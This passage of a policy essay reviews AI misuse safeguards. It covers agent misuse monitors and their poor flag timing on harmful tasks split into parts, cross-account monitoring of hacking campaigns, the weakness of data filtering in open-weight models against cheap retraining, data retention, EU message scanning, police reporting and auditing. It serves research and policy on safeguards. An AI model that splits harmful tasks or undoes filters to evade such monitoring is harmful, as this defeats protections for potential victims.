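Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 simulated conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. Monitors that judged the agent's actions would rank a harmful task divided into parts as more suspicious than a harmless task about 95% of the time.

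The monitors were much worse at timing their flags. The researchers counted a flag as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completed the task. In one conversation, that meant between messages 25 and 68. A flag on message 1 would have interrupted a user who had not yet done anything wrong, and a flag on message 71 would have come after the damage. None of the set-ups timed its flags well on divided tasks. Reading whole conversations therefore seems a better basis for closing an account than for stopping an operation in progress. Monitors can also flag a conversation in which the model goes on to refuse, so flag counts are a poor measure of the harm a model has done.

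A developer can also look for connections between accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups similar requests from different users and adds up weak signs of misuse. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model judges its requests together. In a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of hacking campaigns, while a standard monitor caught 55%. Both interrupted 1.47% of harmless conversations. The new monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

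The advantage shrinks as the share of harmless traffic grows, and real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would wrongly interrupt about 1.5 million of them. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tended to reuse variants of the same trick across accounts.

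If no monitor detects that the parts of a project are connected, someone may still be able to stop it at a later step, where those parts have to come together. For a pathogen, that step may be an order for DNA, which a supplier can screen without knowing how many conversations led to it. For a hacking campaign, it is the attack on the victim's computer, which the victim can repair and monitor.

### Models that anyone can download

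All these methods depend on the developer running the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes filters supplied with an open-weight model as "trivial" for users to disable. The release of such a model also cannot be undone. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

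Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards into the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most promising results so far, which came from removing text about dangerous biology before training. A program searched every document for a list of suspect terms. The strictest version discarded any document with at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a classifier checked some of the suspect documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

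Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects without making them worse at unrelated tasks. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred. But they could still use dangerous information if a user or a search tool supplied it, so filtering protects least against someone who already has the right documents.

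Two papers from October 2026 make the results look weaker. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that someone with suitable data and the skill to retrain a model could undo the 2025 filtering for less than $100 in computing. They also trained protein language models with and without data on viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, and barely affected predictions for other proteins. Yet even for the largest model, about $80 of computing restored the lost performance. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, so the filter was less thorough than the average suggests.

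Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) go further in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the durability reported in 2025 may be an artefact of how the models represented what they had learned, and conclude that removing information does not by itself guarantee that restoring it will be slow.

Researchers test safeguards against different attacks and score them in different ways, so it is hard to say which is best. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common set of tests, which it applies to 21 open-weight models. Filtering may also suit only some operations. For hacking, nobody yet knows whether it can remove the knowledge attackers use without removing what defenders need.

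### Whether delay is worth having

Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to 12 months. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025. By either estimate, a classifier on a leading closed model keeps an operation out of general reach for about a year at most, unless the developers of open-weight models also restrict it.

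Criminals already use the alternatives. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that most groups, apart from the most capable states, would adapt commercial or open-source models. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers, like those in Anthropic's biology cases, also provide access to closed models.

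The centre also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This makes delay more valuable for hacking than for some other operations. If a leading model can find a flaw six months before open-weight models can, software makers have six months to repair it. A six-month delay does little for someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image, and it may be too short to develop a vaccine.

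Added difficulty matters in a similar way. An $80 bill would deter few people, but retraining also takes suitable data, some skill and the patience to find out whether it worked. Those requirements may defeat a teenager or an impulsive criminal, though probably not a government laboratory. Casper and colleagues say that safeguards of this kind can at best make harmful modification "sufficiently onerous", which is a realistic aim if lawmakers don't expect them to prevent it entirely.

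Lawmakers could instead forbid the release of the most capable weights, but that would also have drawbacks. Curl and Rozenshtein note that measures that spread control of AI more widely can make enforcement harder. Conversely, a rule that only hosted models can satisfy would leave a few companies in charge of the technology. The EU's ban on intimate images avoids a choice between easier enforcement and wider control by adjusting a provider's duties to how it released the model.

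### How long companies keep the messages

A classifier can check a message without storing it, but offline monitoring needs a stored copy. Several of Anthropic's biology investigations depended on weeks of messages that would each have meant little alone.

Under terms it announced in 2025, Anthropic could keep consumer conversations that its classifiers had flagged for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI normally kept requests from businesses that built on its models for up to 30 days to check for abuse.

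Banks, hospitals and law firms often want providers to retain none of the data they send, because it includes other people's confidential information. OpenAI has offered this to approved customers, except for images its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. That exception is a sensible rule about an operation, since the images are illegal whoever sends them.

A developer could compromise by keeping only the scores. The account rule described above requires only a record that an account had three flags, not the messages that caused them. But a reviewer could not then tell a virologist from someone planning an attack. For the most dangerous operations, it seems fair to make keeping the messages a condition of access, as Anthropic does by default for the life scientists it approves for Mythos 5.2.

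Stored messages can also reach people the user never considered. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, as possible evidence in a copyright suit by the New York Times. The order excluded business customers that had negotiated zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's general duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

### Scanning private messages in Europe

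European lawmakers have argued since 2022 about a similar problem, whether messaging services should scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. EU privacy rules generally forbid such scanning, but a temporary exemption from 2021 let companies do it voluntarily. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to scan, including for new images and for adults grooming children.

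Supporters argued that voluntary scanning leaves children's safety to each company's goodwill. Opponents, who called the plan "chat control", objected that it would search people under no suspicion and undermine end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to limit scanning orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion and to protect encrypted services.

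National governments were divided for three years. In November 2025 they agreed on a position that left out compulsory scanning and would make the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent. Negotiations with Parliament followed. The exemption was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Commission had proposed to extend it by two years.

The type of scanning matters as much as whether it is compulsory. Software makes few mistakes when it compares images with a list of known illegal ones, much as a copier detects the mark on a banknote. Recognizing a new illegal image or a grooming conversation requires a judgment. Because such messages are a tiny share of the total, even a low error rate could make most flags wrong.

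The rules on messages between people probably don't cover a conversation with a chatbot, since only one side is a person. The user has also chosen to send the text to the company, which must process it to answer. But people tell chatbots things they would not put in an email, so the objection to searching everyone's conversations is at least as serious as it is for messages between people. In the 2026 ban on intimate images, the European Parliament and Council suggest that services that keep control of their systems monitor and report misuse "in full compliance with" EU privacy law. That leaves companies to work out how much monitoring the law allows.

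### When a company should tell the police

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its systems flagged descriptions of violence. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to explain itself and said they would consider legislation. The company then loosened its criteria for contacting the police and said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban.

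Canadian privacy law already allowed, but did not require, companies to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatened someone's life. American federal law similarly lets companies report threats of violence without requiring them to. It does require online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house once they know of it, but they have no general duty to search for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to report suspected crimes that threaten life, but it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as such a service.

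In June 2025 OpenAI knew something that the police in British Columbia may have needed to know, which is a clear reason for a duty to report. But it is hard to define when a company must report. If a law required a report for every flag, the service in the earlier example would send the police 50,000 reports a day, nearly all about novelists, gamers and people venting. Even after a second automated check, six reports in seven would be wrong, and an armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end badly.

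A better trigger would be a human reviewer's judgment that a particular person may seriously hurt someone. Requiring the threat to be imminent as well seems too strict, since the Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after the ban. As with California's rule on deceptive models, the law would also need to require a minimum level of monitoring.

### Who writes the categories and who checks the errors

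Legislators defined the intimate images that the EU bans, but for most biology and hacking requests the developer decides what to forbid. The developer also chooses which error rates to publish.

Those rates depend on the categories. Alfano and colleagues, who work at Reflection AI, used a language model to label their training and test data by answering a fixed series of questions about the company's cyber policy. If the possible answers led to different verdicts on a passage, they left it unlabeled and did not count it in the test. This is a reasonable way to train a monitor, but the 93.1% detection rate therefore measures agreement with one company's policy and leaves out the passages where that policy was hardest to apply.

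An outside auditor could check much of this at modest cost. With 400 planted requests, the auditor could measure a 95% detection rate to within about two percentage points. Specialists could read a random sample of blocked requests to estimate how many were harmless, and compare the results for doctors, students and security testers. The auditor would also need to judge whether the blocked categories are the right ones, because a classifier can accurately enforce a bad rule. Reading blocked requests intrudes on users' privacy again, so the auditor should see them without names and be required to keep them confidential.

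AI companies already invite some outside review. CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026, and outside researchers have examined OpenAI's internal monitoring. Several proposals would make such review more regular. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to grade jailbreaks. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, argues that outside auditors should examine leading developers and have secure access to their unpublished information.

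Longpre's proposal is the cheapest and needs no new agency, but outsiders who can only send requests will learn little about false positives among millions of other users. Measuring those false positives requires the developer's records, which the developer has little reason to share voluntarily if the results may embarrass it. A law that relies on classifiers should give an independent auditor access to those records and require the developer to publish the auditor's findings on both false positives and false negatives.
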